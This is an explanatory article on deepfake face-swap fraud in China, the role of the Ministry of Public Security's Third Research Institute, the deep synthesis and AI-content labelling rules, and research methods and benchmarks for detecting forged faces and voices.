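# Deepfake detection and testing at the Third Research Institute of China's Ministry of Public Security

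## The institute and the face-swap fraud that police flagged in 2023

The Third Research Institute of the Ministry of Public Security (公安部第三研究所) is a state research body in Shanghai that develops technology for China's police and tests security products through centres attached to it. Its field is related to a problem that Chinese police brought to wide notice in 2023: criminals using artificial intelligence to imitate another person's face or voice, either to persuade a victim to hand over money or to get past an identity check. Most public statements about the problem come from other parts of the ministry, from local police and from companies.

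A deepfake is an image, video or voice recording made or altered with machine learning so that a person seems to do or say something they did not. In a face swap, software replaces one person's face with another's in a picture, a recording or a live video. In voice cloning, software uses recordings of a voice to produce new speech in it. Chinese law uses a broader term, deep synthesis, which also covers lawful uses and has had its own rules since January 2023. Journalists and police in China mostly say "AI face-changing" (AI换脸), even for cases in which a criminal animates a still photograph without swapping any faces. This loose usage makes case counts hard to compare.

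### Where the institute sits

The Ministry of Public Security is in charge of policing in China and answers to the State Council, the country's cabinet. It leads most of the civilian police and oversees bureaus, universities and research institutes. The Third Research Institute dated its beginnings to 1978, when it was the Shanghai Public Security Science Research Institute, in a student recruitment notice, *公安三所2019届校园招聘火热启动* (公安部第三研究所, 2018). *The Role of US Technology in China's Public Security System* (Haver, 2022), a study for the threat-intelligence company Recorded Future, reports that it became the 876 Research Institute in 1979 and took its present name in 1984.

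In 2018 the institute had more than 2,200 staff, over 1,900 of them technical specialists. The recruiters listed its fields as network attack and defence, network and technical reconnaissance, Chinese-made encryption, electronic evidence, big data analysis, "intelligent security" and drug testing, among others. Haver's 2022 description lists the same fields in almost the same words, so it probably draws on the institute's own text and is weak as an independent check. Neither description mentions forged faces or voices, but the headings are broad, and work on forged video could easily fall under electronic evidence. The closest match in Haver is an unnamed deep-learning researcher who worked at the institute from 2013 to 2015 on image retrieval, which means finding matching pictures in a large collection. That skill is related to detecting fake pictures, but the task is different.

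The institute also sells products and owns at least six companies. The police of Shanghai's Qingpu district (上海市公安局青浦分局) bought a network data security monitoring platform from it for 4.08 million yuan, with two months allowed for installation and acceptance. The institute signed the contract from 76 Yueyang Road, which Haver gives as its headquarters address.

The ministry's cybersecurity bureau (网络安全保卫局), a different kind of organisation from the institute, takes official decisions and runs police campaigns. An older licensing procedure shows how the two divided the work. Under State Council rules of 1994, anyone selling a dedicated computer security product in China needed a licence. According to the ministry's guide for applicants, *计算机信息系统安全专用产品销售许可服务指南* (2017), applications went to a "classified protection" evaluation centre in Beijing, which the institute lists as its own, and the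 bureau decided whether to grant the licence. Classified protection is the Chinese scheme that grades information systems by importance and sets security requirements for each grade.

Five government agencies changed the arrangement in 2023 with a joint notice, 国家互联网信息办公室's *关于调整网络安全专用产品安全管理有关事项的公告* (2023). Since 1 July of that year, a security product in the official catalogue has needed a certificate or a passed test from a qualified body before anyone may sell or supply it.

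The ministry has a separate Institute of Forensic Science. Product testing was also divided, at least in the past. An old list of software testing bodies from Beijing's municipal government (北京市人民政府), *软件检测机构名单*, has separate entries for the ministry's centres for computer security products, security and police electronics, and forensic products. It also includes a "Third Electronic Research Institute" of the ministry, presumably the Shanghai institute under a variant name. The list gives only the ministry as the parent of these bodies, so it doesn't show which institute ran which centre.

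### One large loss and a rumour

Police in Baotou, Inner Mongolia, reported the case that made face-swap fraud a national topic. A Mr Guo, the legal representative of a company in Fuzhou, lost 4.3 million yuan (roughly 600,000 US dollars) in ten minutes to someone who used face-swapping and voice imitation to pose as a person he knew. *“AI诈骗潮”真的要来了* (2023), by the state news agency Xinhua (新华社), covers this case and a much smaller one from Changzhou. There, a man surnamed Liu received voice messages and a video call from a supposed classmate, saw what looked like the real person, and sent 6,000 yuan as a loan.

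By early June 2023, many news outlets were warning of a coming wave of AI fraud. Police told Xinhua reporters who asked about this that reports of a nationwide outbreak were untrue. They said such cases made up a very small share of fraud, with fewer than ten nationwide. They added that the trend deserved close attention and that one-click face-swap apps could be abused.

An officer from the ministry's pool of experts explained to the reporters why the method had not spread. The fraudster has to collect personal details, many face pictures and voice samples of the person to be imitated, and then generate convincing audio and video from them. He also has to steal that person's account on WeChat, the messaging service, so that the call appears to come from them, and know enough about the victim and the relationship between the two people to carry on the conversation. Because all of this work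 goes into a single target, the method could not in 2023 reach very many people cheaply, which ordinary telephone fraud depends on.

The police argument was a good one for June 2023, but it relied on the high cost of synthesis, which was already falling. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology told the same reporters that synthesis needed less and less computing power and fewer samples, and that a mobile phone was now enough. The police did not offer their correction as a forecast, and it would have been much weaker as one, but it holds up as a statement about the numbers at the time.

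### The 79 cases

Two months later, on 10 August 2023, Sun Jinfeng, a senior official of the ministry's cybersecurity bureau, told a press conference that police had solved 79 cases and arrested 515 people in a special campaign against fraud that used face-swapping. These figures appear at first to conflict with the earlier figure of "fewer than ten". They average about 6.5 suspects per case, which suggests organised groups.

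Accounts differ on when police solved the 79 cases. Xinhua's *Chinese police arrest 515 suspects for deep-fake fraud* (2023) gives no period. Hunan Today's *《孤注一掷》热映,这种新型诈骗逐渐猖獗……* (2023), the Hunan news site's repost of a bilingual China Daily text, gives the period as "in 2020" in Chinese and "since 2020" in English. The English version is more likely to be right, because Sun was reviewing campaigns that the ministry had run every year since 2020, and his other totals, 36,000 cases of personal-information crime and 64,000 suspects, covered the past three years. The sources don't settle the question, but under either reading the 79 cases are not a count for 2023 alone.

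A span of several years would partly reconcile the two statements, and a difference in what the police were counting may account for the rest. The June figure concerned impersonation calls like the one to Mr Guo. But at the August press conference Li Tong, deputy head of the cybersecurity bureau, described criminals who combine photographs, especially identity-card photographs, with names and identity numbers to defeat face-recognition checks. Li said police had responded by working with a state key laboratory and others to test the face checks of widely used apps. If the 79 cases include such attacks, they cover a broader category than the June figure.

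The China Daily text also describes a case in Jinan, Shandong province. A young man surnamed Feng received a message on the video app Douyin from someone who seemed to be a relative and who asked him to add a new account on QQ, another messaging service. A video call followed at once and lasted seven seconds, long enough for Feng to recognise the face and voice. The caller then blamed a bad connection and switched to typing. He claimed to need help passing on a payment, sent two screenshots of transfers that never arrived, and pressed Feng to advance the money in the meantime. Feng sent 300,000 yuan. When the caller asked for another 350,000, Feng became suspicious and phoned his real relative.

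The forged video had to be convincing for seven seconds, and the rest of the fraud relied on ordinary persuasion. Police traced the money through a bank card used at a gold shop in Guangdong and caught six people, whom they were investigating for assisting online crime. There is no explanation in the published account of who made the video or how investigators established that it was synthetic.

### Developments up to 2026

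By 2026, defeating identity checks had become a small industry. The Xinhua (新华社) report *新华调查丨揭秘“AI换脸”诈骗黑色产业链* (2026) describes a case from Jiaozhou, a city under Qingdao in Shandong. The suspects bought names, identity numbers and identity photographs on foreign chat services for 5 to 10 yuan a person. They used foreign AI tools to enlarge and sharpen each photograph and animate it to blink and shake its head, movements commonly required in face checks. They then registered accounts on large social and short-video platforms from phones simulated on cloud servers. When a platform required a face check, a "virtual camera" program fed in the finished video in place of the phone camera's picture.

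Police arrested 14 people in the case, most of them around 20 years old, and seized more than 50,000 synthetic face videos. The group had sold over 80,000 accounts, many at 30 to 50 yuan each, to buyers who used them to advertise foreign gambling and pornography sites. Accounts with a verified name have wider posting rights. The reported illegal gain was a little over 600,000 yuan, or under 8 yuan an account. Either most of the accounts sold for far less than the quoted price, or the police were counting profit after costs. The scheme required much less work per victim than the fraud the police expert described in 2023, because the group could use the same routine on tens of thousands of faces without studying a victim's family or holding a conversation.

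卢 (2026), in *国家安全机关提示：AI语音技术让“耳听”可能“为虚”*, reported on 22 July 2026 that the state security authorities, who belong to a different ministry from the police, were also warning the public that what they hear may be faked with AI voice technology.

Two days later Jiang Guoli, head of the Ministry of Public Security's criminal investigation bureau, set out the ministry's view at a government press conference. As 何 (2026), in *公安部：多措并举应对“AI换脸”“深度伪造”等新型技术犯罪*, reported for the newspaper Science and Technology Daily, Jiang divided new crime with AI into three main types:

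- forging an identity to get into the information systems of government bodies and companies, and stealing information and property there;
- posing as an acquaintance or a person in authority to win a victim's trust, and then defrauding them;
- generating online rumours that disturb public order.

Mr Guo's loss clearly belongs to the second type. The Jiaozhou accounts fit less well because that group forged identities to open new accounts and did not break into anyone's system.

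Jiang also described a risk model, built on large-scale data analysis, that police use to detect fraud before the victim transfers money. It uses four warning signs: frequent video calls from strangers, silent incoming calls that record the person who answers, repeated retrieval of face material within a short time, and video requests from abroad. When fraud seems likely, the system alerts the local police, who try to talk the intended victim out of paying. The silent calls may be preparation for voice cloning, since China Daily had already described in 2023 how fraudsters phone people to record their voices and then clone them.

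These signs are traces of how a fraudster gathers material and makes contact. Using them does not require judging whether a face or voice is genuine, so they would remain useful even against a perfect forgery. But innocent behaviour can look the same, since many people take video calls from abroad. 张 (2026) describes the same crime types and warning signs in a second account of the press conference, *如何应对“AI换脸”“深度伪造”等新型技术犯罪*, written for the Beijing News. Neither newspaper reports how many warnings the model produced or how many were right. The police have also added a tool for checking suspicious recordings to the national anti-fraud app.

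Jiang gave figures only for rumours (over 170 cases and more than 190 people penalised in the first half of 2026) and for inspections of AI services (more than 600). He gave no figure for face-swap fraud in either account. No named member of the Third Research Institute's staff appears to have made a public statement on this fraud.

*当“孙子”的脸可以伪造* (孟, 2026), a column by a Beijing lawyer, gives a later total, citing unnamed media that cited the ministry. By September 2026, police had reportedly solved more than 300 face-swap fraud cases nationwide, involving over 500 million yuan. If that is right, the average case involved well over a million yuan, and the number of solved cases has perhaps quadrupled since the August 2023 announcement. According to the same column, Chinese criminal law has no separate offence for misusing deep synthesis, and prosecutors charge face-swap swindles as ordinary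 fraud. The comparison is therefore shaky, because the totals depend on how consistently police label cases as face-swap fraud.

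## What the deep synthesis rules require and where testing comes in

China's main rules on deepfakes, the Provisions on deep synthesis (互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定), took effect on 10 January 2023, a few months before face-swap fraud became national news. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued them in November 2022 with the industry ministry and the Ministry of Public Security. Their 25 articles cover text, music and virtual scenes as well as faces and voices. Companies must assess the security of face-swap tools, but the rules do not require anyone to test detectors, which are programs that score how likely a recording is to be forged. The rules also do not mention the Third Research Institute.

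### Who has to comply

Under Article 23, a company that runs a face-swapping app is a service provider, another firm that supplies the app's model is a technical supporter, and the app's customer is a user. Most duties fall on the provider, but the supporter shares several of them, including the security assessment.

The Provisions apply to anyone who uses deep synthesis to offer an internet information service in mainland China. Someone who runs face-swap software on their own computer isn't offering a service, so most of the articles probably don't apply to them, although criminal law does.

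The cyberspace administration coordinates supervision. The industry ministry, as telecommunications regulator, and the police supervise services within their own remits, and Article 3 does not divide the work further. Officials from all three may inspect the company, which has to give them technical help and data. If they find a serious security risk, they can order the company to stop registering users or updating content while it fixes the problem.

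### What the app must do

The company has to verify a customer's identity, for instance by mobile number or identity-card number, before the customer can publish anything through the app. It also needs internal systems for data security, handling emergencies and preventing telecom fraud, among other things. Article 7 gives no detail on what the anti-fraud system should do.

In the Chinese text of the deep synthesis rules, Article 14 requires a company to remind customers to tell anyone whose biometric information they are editing and obtain that person's separate consent. If a customer uploads a colleague's photograph, the app has to show a reminder, but the company doesn't have to check that the colleague agreed. AGORA's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), an entry in an English-language database of AI laws, lists notice to people whose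 biometric information is being edited, which may make the requirement sound stronger than it is.

The company must also review what customers upload and what the app produces, with software or by hand. It has to keep a library of features for recognising illegal and "harmful" information, save logs, and report what it finds to the authorities. It can warn the customer, restrict or suspend the service, or close the account. If someone uses the app to spread false information, the company has to refute it promptly.

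Article 16 requires the finished clip to carry a technical label that does not interfere with use. Article 17 also requires a conspicuous label if the clip could confuse or mislead the public, and lists face replacement and voice imitation among such cases. Nobody may use technical means to remove, alter or hide either label.

### The duty to assess security

Two articles require a security assessment. Article 15 applies to any model, template or other tool that generates or edits faces, voices or other biometric information. It sets no minimum number of users and has no exemption for harmless purposes, so it covers the film-clip app's face-swap tool. The company and its supplier may each do the assessment themselves or hire a "professional body". The article does not name any such body or set a deadline, a list of measurements or a pass mark.

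Article 20 requires a provider to carry out an assessment under "relevant state rules" when it launches a new product, app or function that can influence public opinion or mobilise people. These rules appear to be regulations from 2018, which DigiChina, a Stanford University project, translated in *New Rules Target Public Opinion and Mobilization Online in China* (2018). Their definition of such services includes short video, chat groups and information sharing. An app with a public feed where customers post their clips almost certainly falls under these regulations. One that only saves clips to the customer's phone may not, but it would still need the Article 15 assessment.

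The 2018 regulations also let a company choose between assessing itself and hiring a third party, again without naming one. The assessment focuses on eight areas, including security staff, identity checks on users, logs, complaint handling, measures against the spread of illegal information, and arrangements to help the police and the cyberspace authorities. The company sends its report to local offices of both authorities before launch. If its user numbers later rise sharply, or illegal material spreads through the service, it may have to assess again and report within 30 working days.

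Officials review the report on paper. They can order the company to repeat the assessment if the method was plainly unsuitable, and they can inspect the premises. For services with larger risks, provincial authorities bring in experts. The institute could in principle take part as a hired assessor or by lending experts, but DigiChina's translation has no list of approved assessors to show whether it does.

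Before listing a deep synthesis app, an app store must check the app's security assessment and its filing with the cyberspace authorities. Providers whose services can influence public opinion must make this filing under separate rules on recommendation algorithms and then display the filing number.

Neither set of rules requires anyone to test a detector, which means running it on recordings whose origin is already known and counting its mistakes. A security assessor looks at whether the company has adequate staff, records and controls, but might also choose to test a detector when judging how well the company stops illegal content. Article 10 allows human review, so the company doesn't have to own a detector.

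### The labels since September 2025

The Provisions did not specify what a label should look like. The three bodies that issued them, together with the broadcasting regulator, settled much of this in labelling measures (人工智能生成合成内容标识办法) dated 7 March 2025. The measures and a mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025, both took effect on 1 September 2025. Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling* explains that the prefix GB marks a mandatory standard and GB/T a recommended one, and says that a mandatory standard has almost as much authority as law.

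For a face-swap clip, GB 45438-2025 requires a written notice that combines "AI", or the Chinese term for it, with a word for "generated" or "synthesised". The notice must appear at an edge or corner of the opening picture for at least two seconds at normal playback speed. The height of its characters must be at least 5% of the picture's shortest side, or 54 pixels on an upright phone video 1,080 pixels wide. A synthetic voice recording can carry either a spoken notice or the rhythm short-long, short-short, Morse code for "AI".

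The hidden label is in the file's metadata, the descriptive data stored with a picture or recording. A field called "AIGC" records whether the content is synthetic, which provider made it, and the provider's unique number for it. The field also has entries for the platform that distributes the file, and reserved space that a company can choose to use for a digital signature to protect the label.

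When the customer posts the clip on a video platform, the platform has to check the metadata and put a notice next to the post. The measures distinguish three cases, and the standard records each with a number.

| What the platform finds | Notice beside the post | Value in the metadata |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden label that marks the content as synthetic | Synthetic | 1 |
| No hidden label, but the user declares the content synthetic | Possibly synthetic | 2 |
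| No hidden label or declaration, but a visible label or other traces of synthesis | Suspected synthetic | 3 |

The "suspected" category comes closest to requiring platforms to use a detector. But a platform has to post this notice only after it has detected something, and the measures set no limit on its miss rate (the share of forged items it passes as real), so a platform with a poor detector would have fewer notices to post.

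### Why a label does little against a fraudster

Labels work only if someone adds them and leaves them in place. Fraudsters can choose a program that adds none, which is often possible with freely available software or foreign services. The Jiaozhou gang used foreign AI tools.

Article 9 of the labelling measures also lets a provider supply a clip without a visible label if the user requests it and the user agreement makes the user responsible for labelling it. The provider must log who received the clip and keep the logs for at least six months. Those logs could help police after a crime, but the victim never sees them.

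Removing a label takes little skill. A fraudster can cut the first two seconds of a video, crop its corner, or record the screen to make a new file without the old metadata. Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 adopted Guidelines on Identification Methods for AI-Generated Synthetic Video Content* (2025) describes official guidance for writing the hidden label into MP4, MOV and other video formats, with examples for the free programs ffmpeg and exiftool, which can also delete metadata.

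A digital watermark, embedded in the picture or sound itself, would be harder to remove, but the measures encourage watermarks without requiring them. The cyberspace administration told journalists that watermarking media files was still technically difficult or might raise companies' costs. This is a reasonable concession to small developers, but it leaves the compulsory hidden label in the part of the file that is easiest to discard.

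Live fraud is even harder to cover because a victim on a video call has no file whose metadata they could check. A face check fed by a "virtual camera" also receives images without the original file's metadata.

Article 10 prohibits maliciously removing or forging labels and supplying tools to do so. This gives the authorities another violation to pursue, but it will hardly deter someone who is already committing fraud. The labels are more useful for ordinary synthetic videos that people share without knowing their origin, and for tracing a careless offender through the provider's number.

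### The face-recognition rules

In August 2023, the same week the police announced that they had solved 79 face-swap cases, the cyberspace administration published separate draft rules for companies that run face checks. According to Conventus Law's *Facing the Future*, Article 19 of the draft would have required users of face recognition to assess the security and risks of their cameras and identification equipment every year, adjust the "confidence threshold" based on the results, and protect the equipment from attacks and interference.

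The confidence threshold is presumably how closely a face must match the stored one before the system accepts it. Raising it would do little against a video made from the victim's own photograph, because that face may match very well. The yearly assessment might have helped more. The draft article, as Conventus Law describes it, did not mention forged faces, but a serious assessor would have found them hard to ignore.

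The final version has no such article. The Cyberspace Administration of China and the Ministry of Public Security jointly issued it as the *Measures for the Security Management of Facial Recognition Technology Applications* (2025), and it took effect on 1 June 2025. Baker McKenzie's *New rules issued to further regulate application of face recognition technology* (2025) lists other relaxations. A company now has to file with the authorities once it stores the faces of 100,000 people, up from 10,000 in the draft. The regulators also dropped a requirement for level-three classified protection, a fairly high security grade, although a recommended standard still contains it. In *What You Need to Know When Using Facial Recognition Technology in China?*, Gong and Luo (2025) think the regulators wanted to regulate the technology without stifling it.

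Companies must carry out an impact assessment before they use face recognition. It covers the risk that face data will be leaked, stolen or misused, and whether the company's protective measures work. Their systems also need encryption, access control and intrusion detection. A careful company might include forged faces in its assessment, but the final measures do not require it to test liveness detection, which checks that a live person is in front of the camera.

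Other articles may help indirectly. Face data must generally stay on the device that collected it unless the person gives separate consent to sending it over the internet. This could leave forgers with less material. *人脸信息安全保护有了新办法* (2025), a newspaper article credited to the People's Daily, describes illegal platforms selling faces for 0.5 yuan each and criminals combining leaked face data with face swapping. Companies must also offer another way to verify identity when a person refuses a face check, but this won't stop an impostor who chooses the face check.

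### The institute's name in the drafting lists

Chinese standards often list the organisations that drafted them, but the foreword to the labelling standard GB 45438-2025 does not. It names only the office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, which proposed and manages the standard. The institute's absence from the foreword is therefore not evidence of whether it helped draft the standard.

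A related industry-association standard by 刘, 孔 and colleagues (2025) covers how companies manage their labels. It lists 19 organisations, including an electronics research institute under the industry ministry, Zhejiang University and the video company Kuaishou, but not the Third Research Institute.

The institute is one of the 28 drafters of a 2025 draft guide, *面向人工智能的数据标注合规指南*. The guide covers data annotation (标注), in which people or programs tag examples so that a model can learn from them. In English, it is easy to mistake for a standard on labelling synthetic content, but those labels have a different Chinese name (标识). A subsidiary of the phone company China Mobile led the drafting, and the notes do not describe what the institute contributed.

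### Inspections and planned standards in 2026

In the first half of 2026, there were more than 600 inspections of AI services, and police took over 30 enforcement actions, or roughly one for every 20 inspections. The actions included warnings, orders to correct problems, and shutdowns. Jiang Guoli gave the figures at a July press conference, 何 reported, but they cover AI services in general, and it isn't clear how many concerned deep synthesis.

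Jiang also said that police were working on safety standards for synthetic images and AI-written code, and studying a security review system to keep criminals from abusing AI services. A standard for synthetic images could include tests for detectors or apply only to the programs that make the images. Jiang did not say which, and 何's account has nothing on who will draft it.

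## How forged faces, voices and video are detected

No publicly known paper, patent or project on deepfake detection appears to carry the Third Research Institute's name. Some may still exist, since the literature is easier to search by subject than by an author's employer, and a police laboratory may prefer not to publish. The published methods come from universities, companies and other police bodies.

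*Deepfake Video Detection Using 3DMM Facial Reconstruction Information* (Hu, She and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that checks whether a person's behaviour and looks in a video belong together, since a face swap can put one person's face on another person's mannerisms. Four of the five researchers work at South China University of Technology and one at the ministry's forensic institute. Their program fits a three-dimensional face model to every frame to measure the face's shape, texture, expression and pose. Over a sliding window of frames, it works out how the person behaves from the expression and pose, and what the person looks like from the shape and texture, then compares the two.

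The method reportedly makes fewer errors than similar methods and is more resistant to video compression. But it is tailored to particular people, so it presumably needs genuine footage of whoever appears in the video. An investigator could find that footage easily for a well-known official, but would have more trouble finding it for a fraud victim's relative.

### From a video to a verdict

Most detectors first find the face and crop the picture around it. *Deepfake detection based on 3D face data augmentation* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) used MTCNN, a standard face-finding program, for this step and passed the cropped faces to a neural network that sorts them into real and forged. If the program picks the wrong face in a crowded shot, the result doesn't show whether the intended face is forged.

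The detector then looks for traces of forgery. In *Review of research on face deepfake detection methods*, Yao, Li and colleagues sort the methods by the traces they use. For single pictures, these are irregularities in the pixels or frequencies. For video, they also include inconsistencies over time, biological signs, and mismatches between picture and sound. One of the four reviewers works in the network branch of the Daqing city police.

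Pixel methods often look at the edge of the face, because a face-swapping program has to blend the new face into the old picture. The method in *Local similarity anomaly for general face forgery detection* (2023) measures how similar small areas of the picture are to one another, because blending disturbs that similarity. In tests across the four parts of FaceForensics++, a widely used public collection of 1,000 real and 4,000 forged videos, it was 0.8 to 6.1 percentage points more accurate than rival methods. Methods that look for blending are weak against programs that generate the whole frame, because those programs have no edge to blend.

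Newer generators also leave fewer traces in the texture itself. Many are diffusion models, which build a picture by removing noise step by step. Xu (2026) reports in *Deepfake Face Detection from GAN to Diffusion Model* that the pixel statistics of the faces they generate are so close to those of real photographs that texture-based detectors fail on generators they were not built for.

Frequency methods split a picture into coarse patterns, such as broad areas of light and shade, and fine ones, such as edges and grain. Forgeries can look right to the eye and still have odd fine patterns. One detector, F3-Net, analyses separate frequency components in one branch of its network and local frequency statistics in another, then combines the two. Compression discards much of the fine detail, which makes these methods harder to use on any video that has passed through a messaging app.

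A detector can also compare neighbouring frames of a video. *Deepfake Video Detection Model Based on Consistency of Spatial–Temporal Features* (Zhao, Ge and colleagues, 2020) describes a detector that finds small jumps in facial expression using optical flow, an estimate of how each part of the picture moves between frames. One network analysed the still frames, another analysed the movement, and a final network combined their outputs. The detector reached 98.1% accuracy on FaceForensics++, the dataset it was also trained on.

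If a video has sound, a detector can compare the lip movements with the speech. One method, MDS, measures how badly they mismatch. Another, VFD, is trained to recognize which voices and faces plausibly belong to the same person. A good clone of the right person's voice would presumably get past VFD, though MDS might still detect poorly matched lip movements.

From these traces the detector computes a score and compares it with a threshold. The method in *Detection of Deepfake Portrait Videos Based on Interframe Quantization Parameter Intensity Value* is simple enough to follow by hand. Video encoders save space by storing parts of the picture more coarsely, and the quantisation parameter sets how coarsely. The method measures how this parameter varies between frames, then uses logistic regression to find a reference threshold. In its usual form, logistic regression turns a measurement x into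 a probability p:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + bx))

The values of a and b come from videos of known origin. The probability is one half at x = −a/b, a natural threshold, although an examiner worried about missing forgeries could set it lower and accept more false alarms. The method is meant for court evidence, where an examiner has to explain the result, which is hard to do with a neural network. Its reported accuracy is for forgeries made with one program, DeepFaceLab.

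### Voices and partly forged recordings

A voice detector analyses short slices of sound, much as a video detector analyses frames. Bei, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Chinese data evaluation benchmark for face video forgery detection*, describe one way to prepare the sound. They sample it 16,000 times a second and cut it into 25-millisecond windows that start 10 milliseconds apart. For each window they compute 80 numbers that summarise how the sound's energy is spread over frequency bands, which are spaced roughly the way human hearing separates pitches. A clip of about five seconds gives some 510 windows. Placed side by side, the numbers form a kind of picture, from which a network designed for images can learn to tell real speech from synthetic speech.

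When a video has both picture and sound, a program can combine the results of separate detectors. In hard voting, it counts each detector's real-or-fake result. In soft voting, it averages their scores, so a very confident detector has more influence.

*深度伪造音频检测综述*, a review from the Communication University of China (Xie, Cheng and Ye, 2024), argues that deciding whether a recording is real or fake is only part of the task. Researchers also try to locate the forged parts of partly genuine recordings and trace forgeries to their sources. Tracing could help police connect recordings from different cases.

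A detector that gives one score to a whole file can miss a partly forged recording. Suppose a fraudster takes a genuine one-minute voice message and replaces only the words stating a sum of money. If the new words last two seconds, the other 58 seconds are real, and the average score for the minute will look like that of a genuine message. Scoring each second separately would show where the change is, but it also gives the detector 60 chances to be wrong. If each second of genuine speech had a 1% chance of a false alarm, independent of the others, about 45% of genuine one-minute messages would contain at least one.

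Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2024) built a test data set called PartialFAVCeleb by splicing real and forged audio and video. The share of forged material is adjustable, so researchers can reduce it until a detector fails to detect the forgery.

### Forgeries a detector has not seen before

Zhao and colleagues' score of 98.1% is little evidence of how well their detector would work on forgeries from a new program. A network trained on forgeries from a few programs may learn to recognise flaws that the next program may not produce. The ability to handle unfamiliar forgeries and recordings is called generalisation. It matters more to the police than a high score on a familiar collection because fraudsters choose their own tools.

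*Hierarchical Prototype Learning with Shared Subspace Factorization for Generalizable Deepfake Detection* proposes a detector that adds small trainable parts to DINOv2, a large image model that turns a picture into a list of numbers. The detector learns one prototype, or typical example, for real faces and about ten for forged faces, so that different prototypes can represent different flaws. Many other detectors use a single prototype for all forgeries.

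To find what the forged prototypes have in common, the method then uses singular value decomposition, a standard calculation that finds the directions along which they mostly lie. The largest drop in importance came after the fifth direction, so the method keeps the first five and treats the rest as quirks of individual forgery programs or data sets. It then blends a new face's list of numbers with the part that lies along those five directions. The amount of blending depends on whether the face is closer to the real prototype or the shared forged one. The method classifies the face as real or forged according to which of these two prototypes the blended result resembles more.

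The results are in AUC, the probability that a detector gives a random forged item a higher score than a random real one. Guessing gives 50%. On seven data sets it had not trained on, the detector averaged 91.67%, compared with 84.22% for DINOv2 with ordinary fine-tuning. Its scores ranged from 98.14% on one collection of face swaps to 83.47% on material from the Deepfake Detection Challenge, a 2020 contest data set filmed in many different settings. On faces made or edited by diffusion models, it scored 84.39%.

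Picture quality also matters a great deal. When the researchers tested their method on a forgery type left out of training, it was 93.68% accurate on high-quality video made with the original DeepFakes program. On heavily compressed video made with Face2Face, which transfers expressions from one face to another, it was 74.52% accurate, still better than any method they compared it with.

Most of the false alarms involved low resolution, compression, filters or something covering part of the face. All of these are common on ordinary video calls, so an honest caller with a beauty filter, a poor connection or an old phone might set off the alarm. The missed forgeries were mostly of high quality, with few traces of manipulation, so a careful criminal with a good tool would have the best chance of avoiding detection.

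Chinese companies that sell deepfake detection try to keep up with forgers by copying their methods. RealAI (瑞莱智慧), a firm that grew out of Tsinghua University, checks for forgeries in face verification at banks and government offices and builds case-handling software for the police. Beijing Daily's *AI鉴伪，如何“道高一丈”?* (2026) reports that a team there follows new generators week by week and tries to reproduce how they work.

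The firm also uses a Bayesian neural network, in which each internal weight is a range of likely values instead of a fixed number. The program draws several sets of weights and compares the results they produce. If the results differ widely, the item may come from an unknown generator or may mix human and machine work. This comparison is a useful measure of uncertainty, which an ordinary score often doesn't show well. However, all the sets of weights come from the same training, so they can produce the same wrong result. The newspaper gives no error rates for the product.

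### A Chinese test set

Most public collections of deepfakes show European and American faces, and Bei and colleagues found none in Mandarin. They built one, CHN-DF, with 213,187 real and 221,540 forged videos. Its 2,540 speakers come from two existing Chinese collections, one of which consists of recordings of presenters on China's main television news.

The team made the forgeries with 12 tools. Some swap faces, animate a face or generate video from a text description. Others match lips to new speech, clone a voice, convert text into speech or attach the sound from another video. The team deleted clips if software could not clearly find a face in them or if they scored badly on a measure of image quality. Volunteers with experience in computer vision removed clips with visible faults. No speaker appears in both the training and the test material, so a detector can't succeed by memorising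 faces.

Bei and colleagues trained and tested 16 detectors. Accuracy stayed below 85% on video alone and below 70% on video with sound. They also give ceilings of 0.87 and 0.6 for four measures taken together, including accuracy. The 0.6 ceiling is very low, since about 51% of the videos are forged and a program that called every video forged would be about 51% accurate.

These scores are hard to apply to police work for several reasons. The 16 programs are a mixed group, and one, Multimodal-2, was designed to classify films from their posters and genres. Bei and colleagues reused the training settings from an older English-language collection, FakeAVCeleb, and better-tuned settings might have raised the scores. On the other hand, the videos were already cropped to the face, so the detectors could not fail at cropping. Several of the forgery tools also date from 2019 to 2021, so a fraudster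 with newer tools could make fakes that are harder to detect.

The evidence that the Chinese dataset CHN-DF is harder than FakeAVCeleb is also limited. Only 50 of 76 scores were lower on CHN-DF. FakeAVCeleb has 500 real videos and 19,500 forged ones, so unless the testers balanced it first, a program could reach 97.5% accuracy by calling every video forged. The stronger finding is that accuracy varied by an average of 19.6% when detectors were moved between different kinds of data.

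Researchers outside China reached a similar conclusion. In 2025, CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, and South Korea's Sungkyunkwan University assessed 16 leading detectors and found that none could reliably identify real-world deepfakes.

### Judging how a face moves

A method from 2026 requires no forgeries for training. An international team that includes the Max Planck Institute for Informatics in Germany trained a model on more than 450 hours of public video of people talking, so that it learned how faces normally move during speech. Liu (2026) explains in *面部动作分析识别深度伪造准确率超95%* that the system uses FLAME, a mathematical face model from computer animation that describes an expression with 53 numbers. The system compares the movements in a video with those the model gives, and a large difference suggests manipulation.

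Because the system isn't trained on fakes from any particular forgery program, it doesn't learn to rely on that program's flaws. Earlier methods that trained only on real videos had the same advantage but were less accurate. This one averaged over 95% accuracy on several established test sets. The team also made a new test set with Sora 2, OpenAI's video generator. Earlier detectors performed at about chance level on it, while the new method caught nearly 95% of the forged videos.

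That is a large improvement on a problem that defeats most detectors. But Liu gives only the share of Sora 2 forgeries caught, not the false alarm rate on real videos of similar quality, which would have to be low for anyone to use the system on millions of ordinary clips. A live face swap may also be harder to detect than a Sora 2 video, because a real person supplies the movements and the software changes only the face. However, the results on older test sets, which commonly include face swaps, suggest that swapping still disturbs the movement enough to notice.

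The system needs powerful hardware for training and isn't yet suitable for real-time use. *A Spatial-Frequency Aware Multi-Scale Fusion Network for Real-Time Deepfake Detection* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a network designed to be fast enough to detect live forgery in settings such as video conferences. It combines pixel and frequency traces.

### The checker in the national anti-fraud app

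The public in China can use a detector through the National Anti-Fraud Centre app (国家反诈中心), which the police promote heavily. The ministry's Criminal Investigation Bureau originally developed the app and released it in March 2021, according to the encyclopedia entry *National Anti-Fraud Center*. In May 2026, *China's anti-fraud app uses AI to combat fake content* (Cao, 2026) reported that the detector, a new feature, looks for traces of AI in images, video, audio and text.

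The feature drew attention because online shops were receiving refund requests with AI-made pictures of damaged goods, from buyers who wanted their money back without returning anything. This kind of tool suits such cases well because a shopkeeper can upload the picture and take time over the answer.

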